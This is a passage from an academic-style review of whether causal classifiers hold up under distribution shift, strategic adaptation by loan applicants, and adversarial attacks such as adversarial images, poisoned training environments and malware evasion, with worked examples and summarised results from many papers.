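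Dawid's objection to invariant causal prediction applies here too. If the outcome has two causes and the training environments differ only in the first, the method returns that cause alone, and a predictor based on it fails when the second cause shifts. But the sets of variables it accepts still include the best invariant set, and a few labels from the new setting can help find it.

### Tests on sensors, images and genes

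Kostin and colleagues also used the light tunnel, with an infrared sensor's reading as the label. They trained on three environments of 10,000 cases each and used the sets accepted by invariant causal prediction as candidates. In the new environment, a model trained on the pooled old data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then the intersection of the accepted sets. The two-step procedure had a low error with few labels, and with more labels it began to outperform choosing the candidate that fitted them best.

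In a second test, models used CLIP features to predict the lamp's brightness from photographs taken inside the tunnel. The 21 candidates came from training with ERM, IRM and GroupDRO on every combination of three environments. When trained on all three, the methods produced nearly the same model, with a large error in the new environment. As labels accumulated, only the two-step procedure moved successfully from matching the best candidate's performance to matching the retrained model's. Choosing the best-fitting candidate led to negative transfer. These results are averages over only five runs, and the candidates here reflect variety in training more than knowledge of a causal graph.

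The third test used the activity of ten genes in human cells, with one gene as the label. Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of features, so Kostin and colleagues used all 512 subsets as candidates. Since this choice of candidates uses no causal knowledge, the experiment can test the adaptation procedure but not the value of causal knowledge. In all three tests, they set the procedure's two cut-offs from an estimate of the noise, which does not guarantee that the theorem's conditions hold.

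### Correcting a model instead of choosing one

Even if none of the candidates is right for the new hospital, one may need only a small correction. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, study linear models in which the label causes the features, so that unlabelled cases can help. They prove that the number of labels needed can depend on r, the number of dimensions in which the mechanisms shift, instead of d, the number of features. With n labelled cases from the new setting, the excess error is then about r/n instead of d/n. If a new scanner changes 100 image features but only along three directions, the hospital needs labels to estimate only about three numbers.

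In one of their examples, the averages of three features shift. A predictor trained to ignore the shift has coefficients of 0.17, 0.22 and 0.26, whereas the best predictor in the new setting has a coefficient of 0.25 for each feature. The developer can calculate the direction of the difference between these two sets of coefficients from old data and new unlabelled cases, and needs labels only to determine how far to move in that direction.

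The right starting point and directions depend on which mechanism has shifted. A developer who doesn't know can try several corrections, each based on a different assumption, and use a small set of held-out labels to choose among them. Ha and Chen prove that choosing this way adds a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the number of corrections tried.

Some corrections work without a causal model. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, wrote table rows out as text and used a language model to turn them into numerical features. Across 7,650 pairs of old and new settings, these features alone made models more robust only some of the time, but models trained on them adapted well with as few as 32 labelled cases from the new setting. A developer with little causal knowledge may therefore get similar help from the general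 knowledge in a pretrained model.

### How many local patients make the old data obsolete?

Londschien and colleagues measured when to switch to local data in intensive care. They compared a model trained on other hospitals, the same model refitted with local patients, and a model trained on local patients alone. For linear models, refitting means choosing coefficients b that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − b′xᵢ)² + α·‖b − b_ext‖²

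where the sum runs over local cases and b_ext are the external model's coefficients. A large α keeps the external model almost unchanged, and α = 0 ignores it. For boosted trees, they kept each tree's structure and updated only the numbers it predicts.

With very few local patients, using the external model unchanged worked best. With more, refitting it worked best, and with more still, the local model did. For five of the nine databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once the hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000. For the Chinese children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine. The anchor penalty accounts for at most about half of this benefit, and the rest comes from the external data themselves.

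Causal knowledge is most useful when a hospital has no diagnoses yet and must rely on assumptions about what has stayed stable. With a few dozen or a few hundred diagnoses, a short list of causal candidates can still beat retraining if there are many features and one of the candidates suits the new setting. Retraining becomes a better option as diagnoses accumulate, especially if the shifted features remain informative. Kostin and colleagues' bounds explain this choice for linear regression, but the numbers do not carry over directly to classifiers, whose accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the squared error.

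The bounds also assume that the labelled cases are a random sample from the new setting. A hospital that confirms diagnoses only for patients its classifier flags does not have such a sample. It would need to test some unflagged patients too before it could use the labels to compare models fairly.

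## Does a causal classifier hold up when people adapt to it?

Most of the shifts so far would have happened whether or not anyone used the classifier. But a bank that uses a classifier to decide on loans gives applicants a reason to change their features, so, as in the Lucas critique, using the predictions changes the behaviour they are based on. An applicant can take a better-paid job, which makes repayment more likely, or open extra credit lines just to raise a credit score. Both are strategic adaptation, a change people make to their own features to get a better prediction. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) notes that even creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines to raise their scores.

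The usual model assumes that applicants know the classifier. An applicant with features x moves to the features x′ that maximise

δ·f(x′) − cost(x, x′)

where f(x′) is 1 if the bank accepts and 0 if it refuses, and δ is what the loan is worth to the applicant. Applicants therefore adapt only if they can get accepted for at most δ, their budget, and they stop as soon as they reach the bank's cut-off. Early work on strategic classification assumed that adaptation never changes the label, so the bank's best response was to demand more of everyone.

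### Improvement and gaming

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, treat adaptation as an intervention in a structural causal model. The improvement that a classifier f brings about is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

A classifier f gives people an incentive to improve if I(f) is positive, and an incentive to game otherwise. Only a change to a cause of the label can produce improvement. For example, an employer who rewards contributions to open-source software gets better programmers if contributing makes them more skilled, but gets only more contributions if skill leads to contributions and not the reverse.

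A classifier that ignores all causes of the outcome can still lead people to improve it. One of Miller and colleagues' examples has the same equations as the running example with c = 1, so we can read X1 as income, Y as ability to repay and X2 as a credit score. The bank rewards only the score. If changing both features together takes less effort than changing them separately, applicants also raise their income, which raises their ability to repay. The incentive therefore depends on the effort each change takes as well as on the causal graph.

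Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone who can always design good incentives can work out causal directions. Suppose we know which variables have a direct causal link but not the direction of each link. For a linked pair A and B, we make B the label and assume people can freely change A but can't directly change anything else. We then try to design a classifier that leads people to improve B. This is possible if A causes B and some change to A raises B on average, but impossible if B causes A. Repeating this for every linked pair gives us all the causal directions, which we generally can't get from observational data.

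This rules out a general method that needs no causal knowledge. A bank can still run a randomised trial of one incentive and check whether repayments rise, because the trial itself supplies the causal knowledge.

According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), many later papers divide features into causal ones, which people can use to improve, and proxies, which they can only game. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that this division can be meaningless because an observed feature may change for several hidden reasons. For example, a test score can rise because a pupil studied or because someone leaked the questions.

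### Two shifts at once

In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) study how adaptation affects the data distribution. In their model, causal features X_c and unmeasured causes U determine the label. Other features X_r are associated with U but do not affect the label.

If the classifier uses only X_r, adaptation changes both P(X) and P(Y|X). Suppose 80 per cent of applicants with a score of 60 repay, and 60 per cent of those with a score of 50. The bank sets its cut-off at 60, and everyone with a score of 50 raises it to 60 without becoming more likely to repay. If the two groups are equally large, only 70 per cent of applicants with a score of 60 now repay.

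If the classifier uses only X_c, and X_c is independent of U, then P(Y|X_c) stays the same when people adapt. People who raise their income to a given level repay as often as people who already earned that much. Only the distribution of X_c changes, which is covariate shift. This can still reduce accuracy if people move to values of X_c where the training data were sparse.

A classifier that uses all the features generally faces both problems. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm, CSERM, nevertheless keeps them all, and retrains in rounds:

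1. Fit a model h that predicts the label from the features people had before adapting.
2. Train the classifier on simulated responses. For people who would move, take the label from h, using their new causal features and their old non-causal ones, because gaming does not change U.
3. Deploy the classifier and collect the adapted features and new labels. Estimate what each person's non-causal features were before adapting, and refit h.
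4. Repeat, with a term in the objective that encourages people to move to regions with little data, so that h improves there.

They tested it on public data about card fraud and spam, but generated the labels from their own model and simulated all the responses. The table compares CSERM with ERM and with a strategic method that anticipates movement but assumes labels never change. "Net improvement" is the rise in the percentage of people with a positive label. Welfare is the average benefit to the people classified minus their costs, on a scale from −1 to 1.

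| Method | Fraud: accuracy (%) | Fraud: net improvement | Fraud: welfare | Spam: accuracy (%) | Spam: net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 75.4 | 0.4 |
| Strategic, fixed labels | 78.4 | 0.8 | −0.16 | 84.0 | −7.2 |
| CSERM | 87.8 | 12.2 | −0.65 | 92.7 | 3.1 |

In the spam task, Horowitz and Rosenfeld made one causal feature helpful in moderation and harmful in excess. The fixed-label method pushed people into the harmful range, but its own accuracy estimate of 91 per cent did not account for this.

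These results favour modelling the causes without discarding the other features. Repeated ERM with only causal features improved much less over the rounds than CSERM did. CSERM's accuracy fell slowly as the researchers put more features in the wrong category, but quickly when they dropped those features instead.

### When a causal classifier makes no errors

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, give conditions under which a classifier that uses only causal features is the best possible. In their model, a hidden confounder U influences both the label and a spurious feature X_s, and the label is positive if a score s(X_c, U) is at least zero. The conditions are:

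- The score is continuous in X_c, and for every value of U it rises, or at least never falls, in the same directions.
- Some values of X_c are ambiguous, meaning that the label depends on U. From any of them, a change of limited size leads to a point where the label is positive whatever U is.
- The cost of adapting is the distance moved, measured by a standard norm.

Then some causal classifier makes no errors after adaptation, as long as the budget δ is at least the greatest distance across the ambiguous region. The bank sets its cut-off at the top edge of that region, where even applicants with the worst U repay. Everyone in the region can reach the cut-off and then repays. Anyone who stays below it would have defaulted. The classifier still makes no errors if budgets grow, because applicants who start further away also become creditworthy by reaching the cut-off.

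In one of Góis and colleagues' examples, income X_c is uniform between −1 and 1, U is a fair coin toss, and an applicant repays if X_c + 0.5·U ≥ 0. The spurious feature X_s is uniform on an interval of length 2 centred on U. Incomes between −0.5 and 0 are ambiguous, so the theorem applies once δ reaches 0.5. The table gives error rates after adaptation, calculated from the example's equations.

| Budget δ | Best linear classifier (%) | Income only, cut-off at 0 (%) |
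|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1/3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When adaptation is small, the spurious feature is worth using, because it still carries information about U and few people can cross the ambiguous region. The causal classifier becomes optimal at δ = 1/3, a smaller value than the theorem guarantees. Góis and colleagues have no general result for budgets too small to cross the region.

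A classifier that uses causal features also needs the right cut-off. Suppose 60 per cent of applicants, rather than half, have U = 1. A bank that trains on past data, using income alone, finds that most people with incomes between −0.5 and 0 repay, so it sets its cut-off at −0.5 and expects an error rate of 10 per cent. With δ = 0.5, everyone below −0.5 moves up to it, the bank accepts every applicant, and 20 per cent default. A cut-off at 0 would have produced no errors, but to find it the bank has to know where the ambiguous region ends.

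### When the noise has no bound

No income guarantees repayment if illness or divorce can ruin any borrower. For such cases, Góis and colleagues let the label be random, with probability g = P(Y=1|X_c,U), and split the cross-entropy loss after adaptation into three parts:

loss = incomplete information error + transfer error + E[H(g)]

Let f be the classifier trained on past data, and f* the best classifier of the same type for the adapted population. The incomplete information error is the average divergence between g and f*, which arises because the bank does not observe U. The transfer error is the extra loss from using f instead of f*. The last term is the randomness that would remain even if the bank knew U.

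An optimal causal classifier has no transfer error, because P(Y|X_c) does not change, but it has higher incomplete information error because it ignores what X_s reveals about U. A classifier that uses all the features can have unlimited transfer error. For example, a bank might require a predicted repayment probability of 99 per cent, which applicants reach by changing X_s. If only 70 per cent of them repay, the loss on this group is 2.0 bits per applicant, compared with 0.88 bits if the classifier had correctly predicted 70 per cent. The loss grows without limit as the required probability approaches 100 per cent.

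The guarantee for the causal classifier is weak. With no transfer error, its loss is at most 1 bit, but a classifier that gives everyone a probability of 50 per cent meets the same bound. Accurate probabilities also do not ensure accurate decisions. If the bank accepts anyone with a predicted probability of at least 50 per cent, applicants who adapt stop adapting at exactly 50 per cent, and the bank makes the wrong decision for half of them.

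### The experiments

Góis and colleagues simulated data from a linear version of their model and searched a grid of linear classifiers for the one with the fewest errors after adaptation. As the budget rose, the best classifier put less and less weight on the spurious feature, and eventually none. They also optimised classifiers for one budget and tested them on another. When the test budget was larger, classifiers that used the spurious feature lost accuracy, while those restricted to the causal feature did not.

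A further experiment used ordinary logistic regressions trained on data from before people adapted, and varied how hard each feature was to change. When the spurious feature was much easier to change, the causal classifier had a far lower loss. When the causal feature was easier to change, people had little reason to game the classifier by changing the spurious one. The spurious feature therefore remained a good proxy for U, and the classifier that used both features did slightly better. A bank that doesn't know how hard each feature is for its applicants to change therefore risks less with the causal classifier.

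The pattern was the same when they took the features from a public credit dataset, with income as the causal feature and age as the spurious one. They still generated U and the labels themselves. Age is also an odd choice because applicants can misreport it but cannot change it. These experiments confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about how real borrowers behave.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a different approach on real people in a large field experiment in Kenya. Decision rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour is to manipulate outperformed rules from standard supervised learning. This supports modelling that difficulty, which is compatible with using causal features, but the experiment didn't test whether causal features help.

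### Who pays for robustness?

Milli and colleagues argue that making a classifier robust to strategic behaviour benefits the institution but harms the people it classifies. They define a classifier's social burden as the average effort or money that people with a positive label would need to spend to get accepted. They assume that adapting doesn't change a person's label, and that reaching a higher probability of a positive label takes more effort or money. If so, any cut-off that is more accurate after people adapt than the one chosen without accounting for adaptation also imposes a higher burden.

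The burden can also be unequal. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Under the simple assumption that the effort of raising a score is proportional to the increase, a higher cut-off widened the gap in burden between the two groups. A gap can arise even between groups with identical scores if one finds it harder to adapt. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a cut-off between the ordinary one and the most accurate one.

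Góis and colleagues reply that the picture changes when adaptation can improve the label and applicants care about what happens after the loan. They compare a naive bank, which assumes nobody will adapt, with a strategic one. If applicants care only about being accepted, they prove that the switch to a strategic bank leaves applicants worse off on average, in agreement with Milli and colleagues. But a borrower who defaults may lose a home. If being accepted and then defaulting costs an applicant δ₂, the switch benefits applicants on average when

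δ₂ > (C + δ·P(lose the loan)) / P(avoid a default)

Here C is the average increase in adaptation costs. The two probabilities are the share of applicants whom only the naive bank would accept, and the share who would default under the naive bank but not under the strategic one.

In the income example with δ = 0.5, the naive bank accepts 87 per cent of applicants, and 16 per cent of all applicants borrow and default. The strategic bank accepts 75 per cent, and nobody defaults. Applicants are better off on average with the strategic bank if a default costs them more than about 0.43, which is less than the loan is worth to them.

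This does not refute the earlier finding, because both effects occur in the same example. Applicants who would have repaid without changing anything need to spend an average of about 0.007 to satisfy the naive bank and 0.05 to satisfy the strategic one, about seven times as much. The average gain comes from people who no longer default, but some of the cost falls on people who would have repaid anyway. CSERM's low welfare score in the fraud experiment is consistent with both papers, since that score includes the costs of adapting but not the harm of a wrong acceptance.

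A bank that mistakes all improvement for gaming can set its cut-off too high. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) assume that P(Y|X) stays the same when people adapt. With one feature, they prove that the best cut-off is at least as high as it would be if nobody adapted, but no higher than it would be if people only gamed the classifier.

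### Cheap lies and missing causes

The theorems assume that when applicants change a causal feature, the change is real. But a bank sees the income an applicant reports, and overstating it doesn't make the applicant more able to repay. Reported income is an effect of true income in the causal graph, so applicants can game a classifier that uses it just as they can any other. The main difference between an applicant's lie and an attacker's falsified input is that the applicant wants to get a loan rather than defeat the system.

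Whether people lie or improve depends partly on the risk of being caught. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who can get a loan by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6, faking income at 0.3 or faking assets at 0.2. Getting caught costs 2, including the lost loan. If the bank checks 5 per cent of claims, faking assets has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it checks 40 per cent, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The causal graph and the classifier are the same in both cases. Checking 20 per cent would be enough, and the paper warns against checking more than necessary because audits sometimes accuse honest applicants.

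Unmeasured causes of the label are harder to deal with, because the result that P(Y|X_c) stays the same when people adapt requires the measured causes to be independent of them. Góis and colleagues build this independence into their causal graph, but their own example seems to violate it. They treat education as spurious because socioeconomic status influences both education and repayment, but socioeconomic status surely influences income too.

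Suppose 80 per cent of high earners are thrifty, but only 20 per cent of low earners are, and the bank does not record thrift. Among high earners, 95 per cent of the thrifty and 65 per cent of the others repay. Among low earners, the figures are 75 and 45 per cent. The bank therefore sees repayment rates of 89 per cent for high earners and 51 per cent for low earners. If low earners raise their incomes but not their thrift, their repayment rate rises from 51 to 71 per cent. The bank predicts 89 per cent, so it overestimates their repayment rate by 18 percentage points even though it used only a causal feature.

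The zero-error theorem still holds despite this problem, because its cut-off is safe for every value of U. But it applies only if there are incomes at which even the least thrifty always repay, and here 35 per cent of unthrifty high earners default. CSERM can learn from the repayments of people who have adapted. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) shows a related benefit in linear models. A decision-maker who observes every causal feature can reward changes that make those features vary in more informative directions, and so estimate their effects more accurately. Even without recording thrift, the bank could find out how often the new high earners repay, but only after lending to some of them.

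## Does a causal classifier hold up against an attacker?

An attacker changes a classifier's inputs or training data to make it give wrong answers. For example, a spammer wants a message to get past a filter, and a malware writer wants a detector to classify a program as benign. A causal predictor's guarantee covers changes of any size to the features themselves, as long as the mechanism that produces the label stays the same. But an attacker usually needs to change only the data that the classifier receives, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

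### Real changes and false records

In the running example (exposure X1 → severity Y → reading X2) with an analyser of sensitivity c = 1, suppose a patient moves to a more polluted district and their actual exposure rises by δ. Their severity and the reading then both rise by δ on average. The mean squared error stays at 1 for the causal predictor X1 and at 0.5 for (X1 + X2)/2.

Now suppose someone adds δ to the recorded exposure but leaves the true exposure unchanged, so the classifier receives R = X1 + δ. Like the income a loan applicant reports, R is only an effect of the true value, so changing R does not change severity. P(Y|X1) stays the same, but P(Y|R) changes. True exposure is now a hidden confounder of the record and the label. The table shows the errors when the same change affects every patient.

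| What changes by δ | Exposure alone | (X1 + X2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| True exposure | 1 | 0.5 |
| Record of exposure | 1 + δ² | 0.5 + δ²/4 |
| Record of the reading | 1 | 0.5 + δ²/4 |
| Both records | 1 + δ² | 0.5 + δ² |

If the attacker can falsify exposure, the causal predictor does worse than the other predictor at every δ, because it puts all its weight on the false record. If the attacker can falsify only the reading, the causal predictor is unaffected and does better once δ exceeds about 1.41. Whether causal prediction helps therefore depends on which records the attacker can change, and a graph of exposure, severity and reading doesn't show this.

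*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states that a causal model's equations are valid, by definition, only under the interventions that whoever specified the model chose to allow. According to the paper, attacks should still be harder against a predictor that approximates a causal mechanism. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on images.

### Causal accounts of adversarial examples

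An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for a person to notice that still alters the classifier's answer. In an image, the attacker changes the pixels but not the photographed object. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer alters the training images to raise the network's loss, then trains the network on them.

In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) attribute adversarial examples to spurious associations. In their graph, an image has two causes, its content and its style, and only the content determines the label. Content and style are independent, but they become associated when the image is held fixed, because both cause it. A network can therefore learn to predict the label partly from style. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker exploits this by finding an alteration that changes the relation between style and label.

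The method adds a term to adversarial training that makes the relation between style and label similar in original and altered images. Without that term, the method is the same as ordinary adversarial training or TRADES, a variant that trains the network to give an altered image the same answer as the original. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack refines its alteration over 20 steps and may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

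| Method | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.6 | 51.9 |
| Adversarial training with the causal term | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| TRADES | 81.4 | 53.6 |
| TRADES with the causal term | 81.2 | 54.6 |

With a larger network and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, the causal term added 2.0 and 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the 20-step attack to their defence, but this attack lowered accuracy only from 51.8 to 51.7 per cent. Running the original attack for 100 steps lowered it to about 48 per cent, so the adapted attack was not the hardest test available. The method also assumes that style is the part of the network's representation orthogonal to the part used for prediction. Style itself is not observed, and nothing ensures that this part corresponds to real non-causes of the label.

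Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, try to do without adversarial training. They blame hidden confounders such as local textures, and use an instrumental variable to remove their influence. Their method, CiiV, covers each image with random masks that leave more pixels visible around a chosen point, as the retina does. They assume that the evidence from real shapes grows in proportion to α, the share of the image that a mask leaves visible, while the evidence from textures does not. If h(xᵣ) is the network's representation of the image under mask r, then for any two masks r and s

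αₛ·h(xᵣ) = αᵣ·h(xₛ)

and the training loss penalises departures from this equality. On an artificial set of triangles, squares and circles with coloured blocks, attacks on an ordinary network mostly changed the colours, whereas attacks on the CiiV network changed the shapes.

On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, CiiV and adversarial training both reached 43.2 per cent accuracy, and CiiV was more accurate on the original images (86.9 against 83.9). On mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of larger photographs, CiiV reached 8.7 per cent under attack, against 13.5 for adversarial training. Combining the two gave 54.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 19.3 on mini-ImageNet. An undefended network classified almost none of the altered images correctly, so most of the robustness in Zhang and colleagues' table comes from adversarial training, and the causal term adds one to three points.

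Two details weaken the causal interpretation of CiiV's results. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, CiiV reached 23.1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, but the masks without the causal loss already reached 18.3 per cent. The masks are also random, and randomness can make a network look robust by disrupting the attack. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests randomised defences against an attacker who averages over the randomness, but Tang and colleagues report no such test. When they used one random change of brightness per image instead of averaging over three, CiiV's accuracy under attack rose from 43 to 57 per cent. They think the extra noise suppresses more confounding patterns, but disrupting the attack would also raise the measured accuracy.

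The record of earlier defences justifies this suspicion. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference only obscured the information that attacks rely on, and researchers broke all seven. Other researchers later broke all thirteen defences they examined from 2018 to 2020. Testing a defence no longer always requires a human expert. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), language models attacked published defences and reduced one defence's accuracy from 93 per cent to below 1 per cent.

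Another objection is conceptual. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) agrees that adversarial examples change causally irrelevant features, but argues that causal models may be poorly suited to describing pixels. They may be better suited to higher-level features such as objects, but an attacker changes the pixels from which a network has to infer those features.

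### Why adversarial training can favour the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that defending against small alterations can make a classifier more vulnerable to distribution shift. In their linear model, core features determine the label, and spurious features are only correlated with the core ones. An attacker who knows the label may add any vector of length at most ε to the features. With Gaussian data, the expected squared error of coefficients b under the worst such attack is

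c₂·σ² + (c₁·σ + ε·‖b‖)²

where σ² is the mean squared error without an attack, c₁ is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ is 1 − c₁². If length means ordinary Euclidean distance, ‖b‖ is the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector. Spreading the weight over more features makes that vector shorter. A model that uses only core features lets the attacker spend the whole budget on those.

In the running example, the causal predictor has σ = 1 and ‖b‖ = 1, while (X1 + X2)/2 has 0.71 for both, so by the formula the causal predictor's loss is exactly twice as large at every ε. If ε is 0.72, the best weights are about 0.29 on exposure and 0.43 on the reading, compared with 0.5 on each without an attack. Adversarial training therefore increases the reading's weight relative to exposure, because the reading varies more and is harder for an attack to mask. At a hospital with a broken analyser, the resulting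 predictor has an error of 1.69, up from 1.5.

The effect depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε at once, a classifier that ignores the spurious features does not concentrate the attack on the core ones. Moayeri and colleagues find that, under this kind of attack, adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features only if they have a larger scale than the core features.

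They tested the prediction on 20 adversarially trained image classifiers, ten for each kind of attack. One test, ImageNet-9, places objects on backgrounds from either their own class or a random class. Nine of the ten models trained against Euclidean attacks lost more accuracy than ordinary models when switched to random backgrounds, compared with five of the ten trained against the other kind. The model trained against the largest Euclidean attacks had a relative drop of 18.9 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for its ordinary counterpart. On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds grew for all ten models trained against Euclidean attacks and six of the other ten.

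Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which could explain part of a drop in accuracy on shifted images. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each model's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ordinary ones. The ratio was roughly constant for blurred and noisy images, which keep the association between object and background. It fell for household objects photographed in unusual positions and places, which break that association.

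A spurious feature can even protect against attack. When Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight tint that usually indicated which group the image's class belonged to, accuracy under attack improved by up to four times as much as accuracy on unattacked images. The tint was equally informative in the test data, so the experiment did not test distribution shift, but the result does contradict the claim that adversarial vulnerability always comes from spurious associations.

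The trade-off is not universal either. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyse a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. Training on data in which every feature has been shifted slightly can reduce reliance on the spurious feature if its association with the label is only moderate. If the association is strong, the training can still help when the core feature separates the classes more clearly than the spurious one, but the trade-off returns when the spurious feature separates them more clearly. These results come from theory and synthetic data, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images.

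Some researchers try to combine the two aims. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) formally connects IRM to adversarial training and proposes applying adversarial training separately in each environment. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) treats each type of attack as an environment, so that resisting a new attack means generalising to a new environment. This would address the known problem that adversarial training against one type of attack gives little protection against others. But an attacker chooses the next environment after seeing the defence, which does not happen when a classifier is moved to a new hospital.

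### Corrupted training environments

Invariance methods select features by comparing environments, so anyone who supplies an environment can influence the selection. Even without an attacker, a method given too few environments can keep features that are stable only in training, which *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) calls "spurious invariant features".

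An attacker can create this false stability deliberately. Suppose hospital A's analyser has sensitivity 1, hospital B's has sensitivity 2, and B's patients are more exposed. If an attacker replaces B's readings with ones that look like they came from A's analyser, exposure and the reading together seem to predict severity the same way at both hospitals. IRM and stabilised regression, which look for an accurate invariant predictor, will then use the reading.

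Invariant causal prediction is harder to mislead in this way. It still accepts the set containing only exposure, so the intersection of the accepted sets is still just exposure. To make it name a false cause, an attacker would have to make it reject every set without that feature, including the set of true causes, and accept at least one set with it. An attacker can more easily make the method useless, because tampering with the labels in one environment can make it reject every set. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) derives that the method also rejects every set, under faithfulness and with enough data, when environments affect the label directly.

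An attacker can mislead causal learning even when every record is genuine. In *Deception by Omission*, Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who can withhold records but cannot alter them, for example because their source has signed them cryptographically. In experiments on real and synthetic data, withholding records misled popular algorithms for learning causal structure. The attacker deliberately creates the kind of selection bias that makes two independent diseases look related among patients on a hospital ward.

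Training on data from several sources can also help. If an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the cases in a single dataset, even unlimited data may not let a learner approach the lowest possible error. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that learning remains possible if the attacker instead corrupts a fixed share of the *sources*. In the experiments in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019), a fairly small clean reference dataset was enough to protect learning, even when more than half of the data were corrupted or uninformative.

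Invariance methods complicate the defence of discarding unusual data sources, because the methods need environments that differ. A hospital with a broken analyser provides the best evidence that the analyser's reading is unstable, but its data may also look the most suspicious. A developer who discards that data may lose the environment that would have exposed the reading as a spurious feature.

### Features that are costly to fake

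A developer can choose features by how hard they are to falsify instead of by their place in the causal graph. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) gives the example of fake social media accounts, where an account with many followers costs much more to get than one with few. The table shows the effect of such differences in the running example if the attacker shifts both records in the same direction as far as possible.

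| Largest possible falsification | Exposure alone | (X1 + X2)/2 | Reading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure 0.5, reading 2 | 1.25 | 2.06 | 2.44 |
| Exposure 2, reading 0.5 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 0.78 |

When exposure is the easier record to fake, the best of these predictors uses only an effect of the label. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) accounts for such differences in training by limiting how far the simulated attacker can change each feature, based on how hard that feature is to fake.

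Another defence suits cases where attackers can add features but not remove them. Malware writers often add harmless-looking content because removing code might stop the program from working. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) recommends a monotone classifier for this situation. Its malware score never falls when a feature increases, so additions cannot make a detected program look benign.

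Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested this idea on Android apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Five simulated attackers added harmless code to apps. None evaded a monotone detector, not even the one that knew the whole model and adapted to it. Standard neural detectors add up the evidence from an app's features, so harmless additions can cancel signs of malice. Invariance training like TIF's does not by itself remove this weakness.

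Monotone detectors are more secure but usually less accurate, because they cannot count any feature as evidence that an app is benign. One earlier design lost about 13 per cent of its detection rate. Herzog and colleagues reduce this loss with MalSets, which converts each feature into a list of numbers, keeps the largest value in each position, and combines these values with non-negative weights. Under attack, MalSets had the highest F1 of all the detectors. Its guarantee covers only added features, so an attacker who removes or disguises features could still succeed.

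Monitoring can catch some of the attacks that get past a classifier. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), large alterations made malware look unlike anything in the training data, which triggered a drift monitor. Changing more features could therefore reduce an attacker's success at evading both the classifier and the monitor, though success could rise again when the attacker had more features to choose from.

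In the running example, a hospital that predicts from exposure alone can still use the reading as a check. The difference X2 − X1 normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1.41. If someone adds 1 to every exposure record, the change is hard to see in one patient, but the average over 100 patients moves by about seven standard errors. A new analyser could also cause this shift, so the hospital would have to investigate. If an attacker adds 1 to both records, the difference does not change, and the features have exactly the distribution they would have if patients really were more exposed. Only confirmed diagnoses can then show that severity has not risen.
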